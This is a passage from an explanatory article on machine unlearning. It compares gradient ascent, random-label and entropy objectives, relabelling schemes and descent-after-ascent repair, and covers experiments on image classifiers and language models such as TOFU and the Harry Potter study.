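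When more than 120 forget examples have the feature, retraining lowers the weight, so ascent starts in the right direction but goes much too far. With 150 such examples, the weight should fall from 0.413 to 0.402, but the joint method takes it to −0.179. Stopping ascent at the right time would help in this case. With 194 or more, the joint loss has no minimum and the weight can fall without limit.

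These results also depend on giving the two average losses equal weight. If $\rho$ multiplies the forget term, $c_{\text{joint}}$ in the first example becomes $0.6 - 0.3\rho$. For any $\rho$ below one-sixth, the solution lies between the original and retrained weights, which is better than leaving the model unchanged. But all of that improvement comes from the retain term, and the solution would be even closer to the retrained weights at $\rho = 0$.

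When the learning rate is small, alternating single steps of descent and ascent has nearly the same effect as combining them, except that the penalty counts twice. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also analyse forget and retain examples that share two features in different proportions. They couldn't solve the resulting equations exactly, but numerical bounds show that joint ascent-descent is still harmful for many combinations of forget-set size and correlation.

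### A minimum that fine-tuning cannot leave

Ordinary training on the retain set can fail to repair the damage ascent does to a model, as Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show in another small example. A classifier with two weights receives a number $x$ and its square, and must assign $x$ to a positive or negative class. Its training data contains five negative examples at $x = -1$, four positive ones at 1, one negative one at 3 and four positive ones at 4.

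The best solution for this model is to label every number above zero as positive, which gets 13 of the 14 examples right. Suppose we want to make the model forget two of the four examples at 4. Retraining on the remaining 12 examples gives almost the same solution, which gets 11 of them right.

In the joint method, the two forgotten examples at 4 cancel the two retained ones there, so none of them affects the objective. The best solution is now to label numbers as positive only between zero and some point below 3, which gets the other ten examples right but the two retained examples at 4 wrong. The retain loss has a local minimum near this solution, so later training on the retain set settles at that minimum and doesn't return to the better solution.

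Changing the balance between ascent and descent would fix this example, but the researchers point out that one can build a similar example for any balance. The original example has only two weights, so it proves that such traps exist but doesn't show how common they are in large networks.

### Most runs changed little or broke the model

To test larger models, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues trained ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. They compared gradient ascent with a combined method that, in each pass, takes the ascent steps first and then runs descent on the retain set. For every setting, they compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones.

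The researchers needed so many models because training is partly random, and even two retrained models differ somewhat. Their score, KLoM (KL divergence of margins), allows for this. A model's margin on an image is how strongly it favours the correct class over the others. For each image, KLoM measures how much the distribution of margins among the unlearned models differs from the distribution among the retrained ones. A score of zero means the two groups behave alike on that image. The researchers reported the 95th percentile across images, so a method couldn't score well by matching the retrained models on most images and failing badly on a few. With only 20 or 50 models per group, the scores were too noisy to use.

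The experiments used nine forget sets of 10, 100 or 500 images. Three were random, and the other six contained images with a strong shared influence on the model's predictions. The researchers tried 35 combinations of learning rate and run length for gradient ascent and 48 settings for the combined method, and published every result.

Most runs either left the model close to where it started or broke it. On one set of highly influential images, no run showed signs of unlearning. On random sets, some ascent runs came closer to the reference on the forget images but significantly damaged performance on other data. On one of the influential sets, a few runs of the combined method improved the forget score without breaking the model. Those runs used about 25% as much compute as full retraining to remove only 0.2% of the data.

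Gradient ascent appeared to work in some runs that removed just 10 random images, but only with the right learning rate and stopping point. The researchers could identify these runs only by comparing them with retrained models, which someone using ascent to avoid retraining wouldn't have. If the forget set is small enough and researchers try enough settings, at least one setting is likely to look good in hindsight.

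These experiments show that the methods are unreliable but provide weaker evidence about why. The influential images may differ from random ones in ways other than their correlation with the retain set, and the researchers leave a direct test of that correlation to future work.

### Similar and dissimilar text in language models

*Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods* (Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) compared forget sets that resembled a language model's other training data with forget sets that didn't. The researchers trained T5-base, a 220-million-parameter model, to translate between English and German. Some forget sets contained 512 ordinary sentence pairs, and others contained 512 random ten-character strings of letters and digits. The model saw these sets once, 10 times or 100 times during training, and the researchers then ran 16 steps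 of gradient ascent on one set at a time.

Ascent on the ordinary sentences quickly reduced BLEU, a measure of translation quality based on overlap with human translations, while ascent on the random strings barely affected it. A model trained without any of the forget sets translated about as well as the original, so the drop came from ascent rather than from the loss of those sentences.

Part of the difference is that the model forgot the random strings more slowly under gradient ascent. After one pass, they were still noticeably more predictable to the model than random strings it had never seen. The trade-off between forgetting and translation quality was still better for the random strings, as the overlap argument predicts. Translating one sentence uses vocabulary and grammar that the model needs to translate others, but a random string has little in common with those sentences.

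Ascent also reduced memorisation of similar sentences elsewhere in the training data, even before translation quality fell. The memorisation measure hardly changed for similar sentences that the model had never seen. Ascent may still have harmed performance on them, because the measure compares a sentence's loss with the losses of other unseen sentences. If ascent made all unseen sentences harder to predict by a similar amount, the measure would stay about the same, and the drop in BLEU suggests that something like this happened.

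Including unfamiliar data in gradient ascent can increase the damage to other data. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, taught a model ten facts about each of 20 invented authors from TOFU, then ran gradient ascent on five of them per author. After 60 steps, the average probability of correct answers about other authors had fallen from 0.995 to 0.658. When the ascent also included five facts per author that the model had never learned, the probability fell to 0.412.

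The inner product with the retain gradient was much larger for the unlearned facts than for the learned ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any specific memory to erase, which leaves the gradient acting on things the model uses for many answers. The facts also started with low probabilities, where ascent has its strongest effect. Unlike random strings, they were ordinary English in the same format as the retained data. (The second forget set was also twice as large, which may account for some of the extra damage.)

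The same experiment shows that topic does not reliably predict overlap. Ascent on the five learned facts reduced their average probability to 0.312. The other five facts about the same authors fell only to 0.624, close to the level for facts about unrelated authors.

### How well overlap predicts the damage

In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tracked the inner products over about 60 ascent steps on Llama-2-7B, using the TOFU benchmark. The predicted harm to retained data closely matched the predicted forgetting in size and timing, and most of it occurred between steps 20 and 40. The early layers were affected much more than the middle and later ones, which the researchers interpret as damage to general knowledge. When they limited the ascent, however, the forgetting could outweigh the harm.

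Overlap is less useful for predicting which examples will be damaged. In *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), the model lost more of its original answers on retained examples whose internal representations were closer to the forget set. But Zhao and colleagues calculated overlap scores on a one-billion-parameter Llama model before unlearning, and the scores' rank correlation with the later disturbance to retained examples was only 0.26 to 0.49 across three methods with a retain term. Simpler scores, such as an example's loss, predicted the disturbance about as well. Zhao and colleagues had to approximate the overlap heavily at this scale, so a better estimate might predict the disturbance better.

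To test whether shared structure causes the damage or only correlates with it, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, changed the model and kept the data and unlearning methods fixed. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia. For a share of training that ranged from none to all across the models, text about biology could update only a small group of weights. The larger that share, the more distinct a model's representations of biology were from those of other subjects.

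The researchers then used a form of joint ascent-descent that gives less weight to unlikely tokens. When the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, the most separated models had about a quarter as much damage on the retain data as the ordinary model. This is the most direct evidence so far that shared structure is one cause of the damage, although the altered training may have changed other properties of the models too.

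### When the aim is to lose a subject

The argument about random forget sets applies only when the goal is to match a retrained reference model and the forget set resembles the remaining data. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues limit their work to removing particular examples, not concepts. If the aim is to remove knowledge of a subject, a high loss on the forget set is not evidence of failure.

A high loss on the forget set can match what retraining would produce if the set covers a whole category. When Zhao and colleagues retrained digit classifiers without a random selection of images, the average loss on those images was about 0.33. When they removed every example of one digit, the loss on that digit was about 4.4, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1% for the right answer. Guessing among ten digits would give 10%, but the retrained models had never seen the missing digit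 and confidently chose others. In such cases, ascent moves the forget loss in the right direction, although it can still overshoot.

Gradient overlap is a problem whatever the goal, and it may be worse when unlearning a subject than a random sample, because people want to keep closely related subjects. In the experiments by Wybitul and colleagues, unlearning biology reduced performance more in medicine, chemistry and earth science than in less related subjects. The retain set contained no text from those three fields, so no training directly counteracted the damage.

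## What does training on random labels do differently?

Random-label training gives the model something new to predict, whereas gradient ascent only pushes it away from the old answer. The loss therefore has a minimum, so training can settle, and the runaway collapse seen with gradient ascent is much less likely. But the new answer can still be a bad one to learn. What the model learns depends on the replacement, and researchers have used everything from random tokens to plausible substitute text.

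### Five kinds of replacement

Suppose the forget set contains the sentence "Harry Potter's two best friends are Ron and Hermione". Every variant of random-label training keeps the original words up to "are" as input, but trains the model to predict a different continuation.

| Replacement | What the model learns to output |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random tokens | Any token in the vocabulary, with equal probability |
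| Predictions of a randomly initialised model | Almost the same as above |
| A random wrong answer | A definite false answer, such as "Draco and Luna" |
| The response to a different prompt | Fluent text that has nothing to do with the question |
| Plausible substitute text | A generic answer that fits, such as "Sarah and Emily" |

The second variant comes from image classification, where researchers call the untrained model an "incompetent teacher". It spreads its probability almost evenly, so copying it is much like training on random tokens. Yao and colleagues treat the two as equivalent and use random tokens, which don't require running a second model.

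Training on random wrong answers can push a model's accuracy below chance. If a four-option question appears in training with each of its three wrong options equally often, a model that fits this data perfectly gives each wrong option a probability of one third and the right answer zero. A model that had never learned the fact would be right about a quarter of the time. A very low score may therefore mean only that the model has learned to avoid the right answer. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned models on other facts after unlearning and recovered 88% of the original accuracy.

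In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) trained models to respond to harmful prompts with answers to unrelated, harmless questions. They combined this with gradient ascent and a penalty for drifting from the original model on normal prompts. They reasoned that practice in writing grammatical answers, even irrelevant ones, would help the model keep its command of language. On all three models they tested, adding the mismatched answers improved responses to ordinary questions, as scored by a separate model trained to judge quality.

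Adding the mismatched responses did not reliably make the answers to harmful prompts fluent, though. On the largest model, it reduced the share of distinct tokens in those answers from 0.95 to 0.24. When the forget set was a Harry Potter novel, the model mostly repeated a single character with or without the mismatched responses. All these tests applied gradient ascent at the same time, which may explain why the mismatched responses, which were fluent, had so little effect.

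### The gradient for uniform labels

With uniformly random labels, the expected loss at one position is the average of $-\log p_q$ over all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. Writing the probabilities in terms of the logits $z$ gives

$$L = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{q=1}^{V} \log p_q = \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j} - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{q=1}^{V} z_q.$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$, and the derivative of the second is $1/V$, so

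$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \frac{1}{V}.$$

A step of ordinary training subtracts $\eta$ times this derivative from each logit. This lowers the logits of tokens with a probability above $1/V$ and raises the logits of those below it. When every token has a probability of $1/V$, all the derivatives are zero and the loss is $\log V$. This is its minimum, because $L$ equals $\log V$ plus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's, and a KL divergence is never negative.

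The same four-token vocabulary as before starts with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. With $\eta = 1$ and $1/V = 0.25$, the logits change by −0.35, −0.05, +0.17 and +0.23, and the new probabilities are about 0.51, 0.34, 0.11 and 0.03. The two unlikely tokens gain probability. The second most likely token also gains, although its logit fell, because the top token's logit fell further.

After five steps the probabilities are about 0.35, 0.33, 0.23 and 0.10. Five steps of ascent on the top token had put 98% of the probability on the second most likely token and lowered the probabilities of the two unlikely tokens.

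The two updates also differ in which tokens they affect most. Ascent barely changes the logit of a true token that the model gives a probability of 0.999, but training on uniform labels lowers it by almost $\eta$. Random-label training therefore immediately affects text the model has memorised. The uniform update ignores which token is the true one, so if the true token was the one with a probability of 0.02, a step of random-label training makes it more likely.

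With a realistic vocabulary, the model rarely reaches the minimum. The most likely tokens lose probability quickly at first, but once 1,000 tokens share the probability equally, each of their logits falls by only about $0.001\eta$ per step, and the distribution flattens very slowly. Individual labels also keep disturbing the model, because the derivative at the uniform distribution is zero only on average and each random label still pulls the model towards one token.

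If the random labels stay the same from one pass to the next, the model can memorise them. In a language model, a loss below $\log V$ on the forget set would be a sign of this memorisation. Cadet and colleagues cite earlier work in which large networks easily fitted randomly labelled images. In their benchmark, a version of random-label training called "successive random labels" did not consistently outperform other methods across image data sets.

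### A uniform target without random draws

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, train towards the same uniform distribution without drawing labels. They maximise the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, and add ordinary training on a retain set. The minimum is the same as for random labels, but the gradient for token $k$ is $p_k(\log p_k + H)$, where $H$ is the entropy. The method therefore starts slowly on memorised text. If the true token has a probability of 0.999 and a single rival has the rest, the true token's logit falls by only about $0.007\eta$.

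The entropy method still did well when the researchers made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people. The model's average score on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, arithmetic and truthfulness fell from 0.566 to 0.529, while joint ascent-descent lowered it to 0.368. Most of the difference between the methods came from short trivia questions (0.485 against 0.074) and school mathematics (0.695 against 0.271). Both methods trained on the same retained people, so this is fairly direct evidence that a bounded forget loss does less damage than ascent. In a separate test on TOFU, the entropy method kept the model useful through nine successive rounds that removed 90% of the invented authors.

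### Why a bounded loss can still do harm

A model that guesses uniformly among all tokens has a finite loss, but it is far above the right level for most text. In the experiment with 100 books, Yao and colleagues estimated that a retrained reference model would have a loss of about 2.3 per token. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8.

The gap is so large because most words in a passage are predictable without any knowledge of that passage. A model that was not trained on a particular novel still predicts "is" after "Hello. My name" and a noun after "the". Training it towards uniform predictions at those positions works against its general ability to predict English. The model is often very confident there, so uniform labels change those predictions the most, and the same patterns occur in nearly all text outside the forget set.

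Yao and colleagues give another example, in which the training data contains two copies of a passage and only one belongs to the forget set. The retrained reference would still have learned the passage from the other copy, so it should not guess at random. They report that training on random labels until the loss converges often markedly reduces general performance, which limits the method to short runs. Even their short runs reduced a six-billion-parameter model's general performance more than plain ascent did.

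Even when the forgotten facts appear nowhere else, the reference model doesn't produce random tokens. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on the retained authors in TOFU and asked it about the forgotten ones. GPT-4o classified 74% of its answers as hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements. For example, the fine-tuned model described one author's father, a civil engineer in the forgotten data, as a "renowned makeup artist".

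Yuan and colleagues take this as a reason not to imitate the reference model. Someone who asked a company to delete their data might find the model inventing facts about them, and might have to reveal the real ones to correct it. This objection is reasonable if the goal is to keep the model silent about a person, but uniform guessing fails if the goal is to match a model that never saw the data.

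Several later methods also flatten the predictions, but more selectively. *What Should LLMs Forget* raises the entropy only at tokens that carry the knowledge to be removed, so it does not disturb grammar. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) flattens only the highest-scoring tokens at selected positions, since a model almost never outputs the thousands of very unlikely ones. The cap in *BLADE* stops training on positions where the predictions are already close to uniform. *BLADE* argues that training further on these positions would needlessly disturb parts of the model that other text depends on.

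### Rewriting Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to train a model on the words it would have predicted if it had never read the books. Plain ascent had not given promising results. They argued that if the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", ascent teaches the model to forget what "my name is" means. If it reads "Harry Potter's two best friends are Ron", ascent needs many steps to make "Ron" unlikely, and the model's top prediction then becomes "Hermione". Replacing each true token with the most probable wrong one would have the same problem.

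Their method worked out a generic label for each token in the books in three steps:

1. They trained a copy of Llama-2-7B-chat further on the books and on a million tokens of synthetic text about them. This "reinforced" copy brought up Harry Potter at the slightest hint, completing "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione. Tokens that it scored higher than the original model did were probably specific to the books.
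2. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 distinctive names and phrases and gave each a generic equivalent, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". The original model then read the translated books and predicted each next token.
3. They combined the two sets of logits and used the highest-scoring token as the label:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{translated}} - 5\,\text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{translated}}).$$

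ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula penalises only the tokens that scored higher in the reinforced copy than in the original model. The researchers then trained the original model on the untranslated books with these labels. The text still mentioned Harry and Hogwarts, but the model learned to continue it as if it were about unfamiliar characters. To avoid teaching the model sentences like "Harry said, 'Hi, my name is Jon'", they left repeated names out of the loss.

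The final training took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for the original model. Based on completions of 300 prompts, a score for familiarity with the Harry Potter books fell from 0.290 to 0.007 in 120 steps. The probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero, and the probability of "the" rose from 9% to 57%. General capability hardly changed. Accuracy fell from 0.577 to 0.557 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, and from 0.440 to 0.414 on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions.

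Both sources of labels mattered. With labels from the reinforced copy alone, the model remained familiar with the books at every setting the researchers tried. Labels from translation alone could match the full method's low familiarity score, but they reduced accuracy more on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Accuracy fell to 0.61, compared with about 0.66 for the full method.

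The model knew more about Harry Potter than the familiarity score suggested. Eldan and Russinovich themselves found that it still completed a prompt about an insult in the wizarding world with "Mudblood". *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) shows that it readily described Harry Potter and Dumbledore when asked in Russian. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), a reply to the experiment, also argues that removing the books is harder than reported.

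In other respects the training went too far. The model's output described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director. In examples from *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024), its output denied that a book series with that name exists. A model retrained without the novels would presumably still have learned about the series from news articles and reviews. Yao, Xu and Liu criticised the method for such false answers and argued that no answer is better than an incorrect one.

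The books were also a convenient test, because they are full of invented names that are easy to find and replace. Eldan and Russinovich doubted that the method would transfer easily to non-fiction, where the content to be removed is often an idea rather than a name. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) needs no dictionary of replacements. It adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the subject's name and records how the predictions change. It then trains the model towards predictions in which fact-related tokens score much lower and other plausible tokens stay near the top.

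### Features the original model never learned

Even training on a well-chosen label may not produce the retrained reference model, because retraining can produce features that the original model lacks. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) proves this for a small two-class model.

Each of their examples has a label of +1 or −1 and two clues to it. One is a shortcut, a number that always has the same sign as the label. The other is a pair of numbers. In the retain set, the label is +1 if the pair's signs match and −1 if they differ, and in the forget set this rule is reversed. The forget set may be a tiny fraction of the data, but its pairs have larger values, chosen so that the two opposite rules cancel exactly. The original model therefore learns only the shortcut. Without the forget set, the pair rule works for every example, and a retrained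 model comes to rely on it so heavily that the shortcut becomes negligible in comparison.

Random-label training doesn't reproduce this change. If the forget set is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, the strength of the shortcut relative to the pair feature approaches

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon},$$

where strength means how much of the variation in the model's internal representation a feature accounts for. With 1% of the data removed, the shortcut ends up about 50 times as strong as the pair feature. Adding ordinary training on the retain set leads to the same limit.

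With two classes, random labels train the model towards 50–50 predictions on the forget set. It reaches them when the pair feature has grown just enough to cancel the shortcut on those examples, which fixes the ratio between the pair feature and the shortcut. A retrained model would instead apply the retained rule to the forgotten examples and get them confidently wrong.

Gradient ascent eventually reaches the same balance of features as retraining from scratch, but it can take almost as long. The original model's predictions on the forget examples are very confident, so ascent starts with tiny updates. The theorem shows that the ratio of the two training times can come arbitrarily close to one if the shortcut is strong enough or the pair feature starts out weak enough.

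Dolgova and colleagues then tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers, not language models. They trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, and removed 20 of the classes. After random-label training, the model correctly classified 93.3% of the retained images, 0.4% of the forgotten ones and 65.1% of the test images. The retrained models scored 100%, 0% and 70.8%, so random-label training looked fairly successful by the usual measures.

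The difference was larger when the researchers reused the models for another task. They replaced each network's final layer and trained only the new layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower. Accuracy was 90.29% for the retrained models and 89.71% for the original ones, but only 75.46% after random-label training, the lowest of the eight methods. Ascent with a retain step reached 84.44%. Accuracy also dropped to 79.62% after ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set alone, so random labels probably did not cause the whole loss.

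Models that lacked more of the retrained models' features tended to lose more accuracy, and those trained on random labels lacked the most. To test whether the missing features caused the loss, the researchers added them back to models from four other methods. This moved accuracy on the flowers towards that of the retrained models, but adding random features did not have the same effect.

A test on the forgotten classes alone can miss these differences. When the researchers trained a new final layer on the retain set, all eight methods scored 0% on the forgotten images, including one that had previously left accuracy on them at 100%. When they also trained the new layer on half of the forgotten images, the models' results diverged again, and models whose features differed more from those of the retrained models generally behaved less like them. The researchers also prove that two models with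 identical outputs can produce different outputs after a single update to the final layer if their features differ.

They found similar mismatches in a different type of network, including when they removed only 4.64% of the training images, chosen for their blue or green borders. But on photographs of house numbers, most methods left the features close to the original model's.

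## Does descent after ascent repair the damage?

Ordinary training after gradient ascent can restore much of a model's average performance, especially if the retain set covers most of what the model originally learned, but no practical retain set for an LLM comes close to that. Abilities that the retain set leaves out can stay damaged even when the average recovers. The further training can also bring back some of the forgotten material.

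### Four ways to combine ascent and descent

Descent-after-ascent needs a learning rate and a length for each of its two phases. The ascent runs for a preset number of steps. If there are too few, the model has forgotten little when the repair begins, and if there are too many, it has already collapsed.

Another option is to alternate. In the simplest version, which *UNO* describes, the model takes an ascent step on the forget set, then a descent step on the retain set, with the same learning rate for both. The interleaved method of Sarmasarkar and colleagues has more controls. It takes one combined step,

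$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(g_R - \rho\, g_F),$$

followed by $q$ steps of ordinary retain training. It repeats this cycle for the first $E$ passes over the data and then trains on the retain set alone. The user has to choose $q$, $\rho$ and $E$.

A third approach combines the two losses in one objective. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2025) minimises $-L_F + \lambda L_R$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the retain term. Apart from its overall scale, this is the earlier joint objective with $\rho = 1/\lambda$.

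The fourth approach, which Yuan and colleagues also describe, replaces the retain loss with the KL penalty for drifting from the original model. The two models start out identical, so the penalty and its gradient are zero and the first step is plain ascent. The penalty takes effect only after the predictions have begun to change. The model can't keep the penalty low by memorising the retain set, which is an advantage, because memorising would also change its predictions. The drawback is having to run the original model, or store its predictions, throughout the process.

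| Procedure | What to tune | What ends the ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Ascent, then retain training | Learning rate and length of each phase | A preset number of passes |
| Alternating steps | Share of ascent steps, their weight, how long to include them | A preset number of passes |
| Weighted sum of losses | Retain weight, learning rate, length of run | The end of the run |
| KL penalty | Penalty weight, learning rate, length of run | The end of the run |

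In all four, the user has to add a separate check for whether the model has forgotten enough.

### A retain term that can't win

If the retain loss in the weighted sum starts at 2 per token, perfect predictions on the retain set would improve the objective by only $2\lambda$. Raising the forget loss can improve it by any amount, because the forget loss has no upper bound.

Suppose the weight on the retained-text loss, $\lambda$, is 1, and a healthy model has an average loss of 2 on retained text and 5 on forgotten text. Its objective is $2 - 5 = -3$. A ruined model that guesses uniformly on retained text has a loss of about 10.8 on it. If its forget loss is 30, its objective is −19.2, which is lower and so counts as much better. Raising $\lambda$ above 2.8 would reverse that ranking, but if the forget loss reached 230, $\lambda$ would have to be above 25, and no fixed weight is large enough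 for every case.

A short training run may not reach such a state. But the retain gradient is weak while the model predicts retained text well and grows only as those predictions get worse, so some damage has to occur before the retain term can counteract the ascent at full strength.

Adding retain training or a KL penalty to ascent makes little difference in a very gentle run. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) compares plain ascent with these two variants on TOFU. When the task was to forget two authors, model utility fell by 0.023 with plain ascent, 0.020 with retain training and 0.022 with a KL penalty. Forget quality stayed below 0.05 for all three. On the larger tasks, plain ascent lowered utility by 0.626.

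### Erasing every digit instead of one

The alternating method failed badly in a *UNO* experiment that tried to stop a model from drawing the digit 1. The model was a variational autoencoder, a network that turns random numbers into images. It had about 630,000 weights and was trained on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits.

After 49 steps, both plain ascent and alternating ascent-descent had removed the 1s, but also the other nine digits. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images, was 20.7 for the original model, 266.9 after the alternating method and 612.3 after plain ascent. The descent steps therefore limited the damage, but the model was still useless.

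The share of generated images that a classifier recognised as 1s had dropped to about 1% within five steps, so by that measure most of the run took place after the method had succeeded. But the measure is a poor guide to when to stop, because a classifier also finds no 1s in meaningless images.

Both methods also failed on larger image models. On one that generates faces, they became numerically unstable and produced blank white images. Another method in the same study takes no ascent steps. It trains on the retain set but removes the part of each step that lies along the forget gradient. On the digits it scored 23.0, close to the original model, which suggests that the ascent steps caused the damage.

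### Repair with most of the original data

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested whether descent-after-ascent left traces of the forgotten data in their image classifier and Shakespeare network.

For the image test, they set aside 4,500 training images from CIFAR-100 as candidates for forgetting. In each run they trained a model on the other 40,500 images and a random half of the candidates, then unlearned that half. They used the model's confidence on each candidate to guess whether it had been in the training data, and could skip unclear cases. After perfect unlearning, the two halves would be indistinguishable, so about half the guesses would be right.

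The number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, a standard measure of how far unlearning differs from retraining. Unlearning instead of retraining can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ nobody can tell an unlearned model from a retrained one, while $\varepsilon = 10$ allows a factor of about 22,000. The bounds below hold with 95% confidence.

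| Method | CIFAR-100, random images | CIFAR-100, mostly separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent, then retain training | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Retain training only | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Interleaved, ascent in every second step | About 100 | 0 | 0.17 to 13.15 |

On CIFAR-100, descent-after-ascent left about as many traces as retain training alone. The settings may explain this. Ascent ran for two passes over the small forget set at a learning rate of 0.001, while retain training ran for 48 passes at a rate that peaked at 0.1. On Shakespeare, the test found almost no traces. There, ascent took up two of the eight passes, and its learning rate was half the retain rate.

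A low value doesn't prove the forgotten text was gone, because a stronger test might raise the bound. But the comparison with retain training alone suggests that the ascent phase made a difference on Shakespeare.

The interleaved method's results depended on what the model had to forget. For images from mostly separate classes, the bound was 0 with ascent in every second step, 18 in every third and 66 in every fifth, but for a random sample it stayed near 100 at all three frequencies. Random forget images share many features with the retained ones, and the researchers suggest that this leaves more for their test to detect. On Shakespeare, the bound fell from 13.15 to 0.17 when the researchers tripled the weight on the forget gradient and continued the ascent steps for seven passes instead of four.

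The models recovered well. The image classifier started with a test accuracy of about 55%. With a random forget set, it scored 54% after descent-after-ascent and 53% after retain training alone. On Shakespeare, accuracy on new text was about 53% both before and after unlearning in nearly every setting. Accuracy therefore did not show whether the bound was 0.17 or 16.

These were favourable conditions for a repair. The retain set held about 90% of the original training data, so the second phase could retrain the model on almost everything it had learned. The repair also took a lot of training. The Shakespeare model had originally trained for only 15 passes, compared with 400 for the image classifier, so its eight passes of unlearning came to more than half of its original run. Training an LLM for the same proportion of its original run would be too expensive.

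### Alternating until the text looks shuffled

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, used ascent and retraining for a different purpose, to find out which kinds of pretraining data give a model which abilities. They made Llama-2-7B forget one of 48 data sets at a time, such as Wikipedia, Python code or examples of one algorithm, and then measured which benchmark scores fell.

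Their method, called GRACE, works as follows:

1. Take 2,000 texts from the data set to be forgotten. Collect other text from RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the pretraining data for the Llama models, and set aside a tenth of it as a check.
2. Run gradient ascent on the 2,000 texts until the model's perplexity on the check text rises above its original level.
3. Train on the rest of the other text, with 30,000 newly sampled examples each round, until perplexity on the check text returns to that level.
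4. Repeat the ascent and the repair until perplexity on the forgotten data reaches a preset endpoint.

They stopped unlearning when the model's perplexity on the target texts reached the original model's perplexity on a shuffled version of those texts. To make the shuffled version, they cut the texts into short pieces of random length and rearranged the pieces. Shuffling destroys the meaning and logic of a text but keeps its vocabulary.

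GRACE therefore has two checks that most ascent methods lack. One pauses the ascent when the model gets worse at predicting other text, and the other ends it. The endpoint is probably much higher than the loss of a model retrained without Wikipedia's mathematics articles, because such a model would still predict real sentences far better than shuffled ones. GRACE raised the loss on those articles by about 1.6 per token, whereas Yao and colleagues aimed for a rise of only 0.28 on the books they used.

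The check on other text also missed some damage, as the perplexities on different parts of Wikipedia show:

| Subject | Before | After forgetting mathematics | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5.60 | 28.14 | 403% |
| Physics | 5.48 | 10.64 | 94% |
| Chemistry | 5.47 | 7.75 | 42% |
| Biology | 5.66 | 6.97 | 23% |
| Economics | 5.51 | 6.66 | 21% |
| Psychology | 6.15 | 7.05 | 15% |
| History | 5.41 | 6.06 | 12% |
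| Law | 4.69 | 5.08 | 8% |
| Linguistics | 5.85 | 5.97 | 2% |

The researchers describe the last four subjects as unaffected, but the increases for psychology and history are not negligible. Physics makes up only a small part of a broad sample of text, so perplexity on physics text can nearly double while the average over the sample barely changes.

Benchmark scores were just as uneven. After the model had forgotten examples of backtracking, a search technique in programming, its MMLU score fell only slightly, from 45.9% to 45.2%. But its HumanEval score fell from 12.8% to zero, and its score on a reading test for middle-school pupils fell from 40.4% to 29.0%.

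Zhao, Du and colleagues interpret falls like the last one as evidence that training on code helps a model understand text. The reading score fell by 8 to 12 points after the model forgot any of eight programming techniques, including binary search and dynamic programming. Damage from the unlearning method, common to all the runs, could also explain this pattern. Retrained models could separate the two explanations, but the researchers used unlearning because retraining was too expensive.

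### What the retain data leave out

After unlearning, an LLM should still perform well on almost all the kinds of text it was trained on. *RePAIR* (2026) argues that this text is too diverse for anyone to collect a full retain set, and that ascent therefore still erodes a model's usefulness. Even with adequate retain data, a repair can settle on a worse solution than the original, as it did when the two-weight classifier got stuck in a local minimum.

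A model can improve on its retain set while getting worse on other questions. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, used joint ascent-descent to make a three-billion-parameter Llama model forget the 1986 Challenger disaster. When they trained it with an existing set of questions about historical events, its score on the retain questions used in training rose from 27.7% to 44.9%. But its score fell from 86% to 64% on new general-knowledge questions, and from 44% to zero on questions about the space shuttle Challenger that didn't concern the disaster.

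The researchers then built a retain set that marked the boundary of the topic more carefully. It included questions related to the disaster to varying degrees, from the shuttle's earlier flights to other accidents. Some questions had the same form as the forgotten ones, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Others used the same words in another sense, such as how deep the Challenger Deep in the Pacific is.

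With this data, the average score on new retain questions was 45.2%, compared with 23.8% for the older data and 51.1% for the original model. Forgetting also improved, with the share of target facts recoverable under at least one wording falling from 16% to 4%. The new data also included more varied questions about the forgotten facts, so the retain set may not account for all of the improvement. The retain score for NPO fell slightly, from 40.8% to 39.8%, so the better data didn't help every method.

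### Close neighbours or general text?

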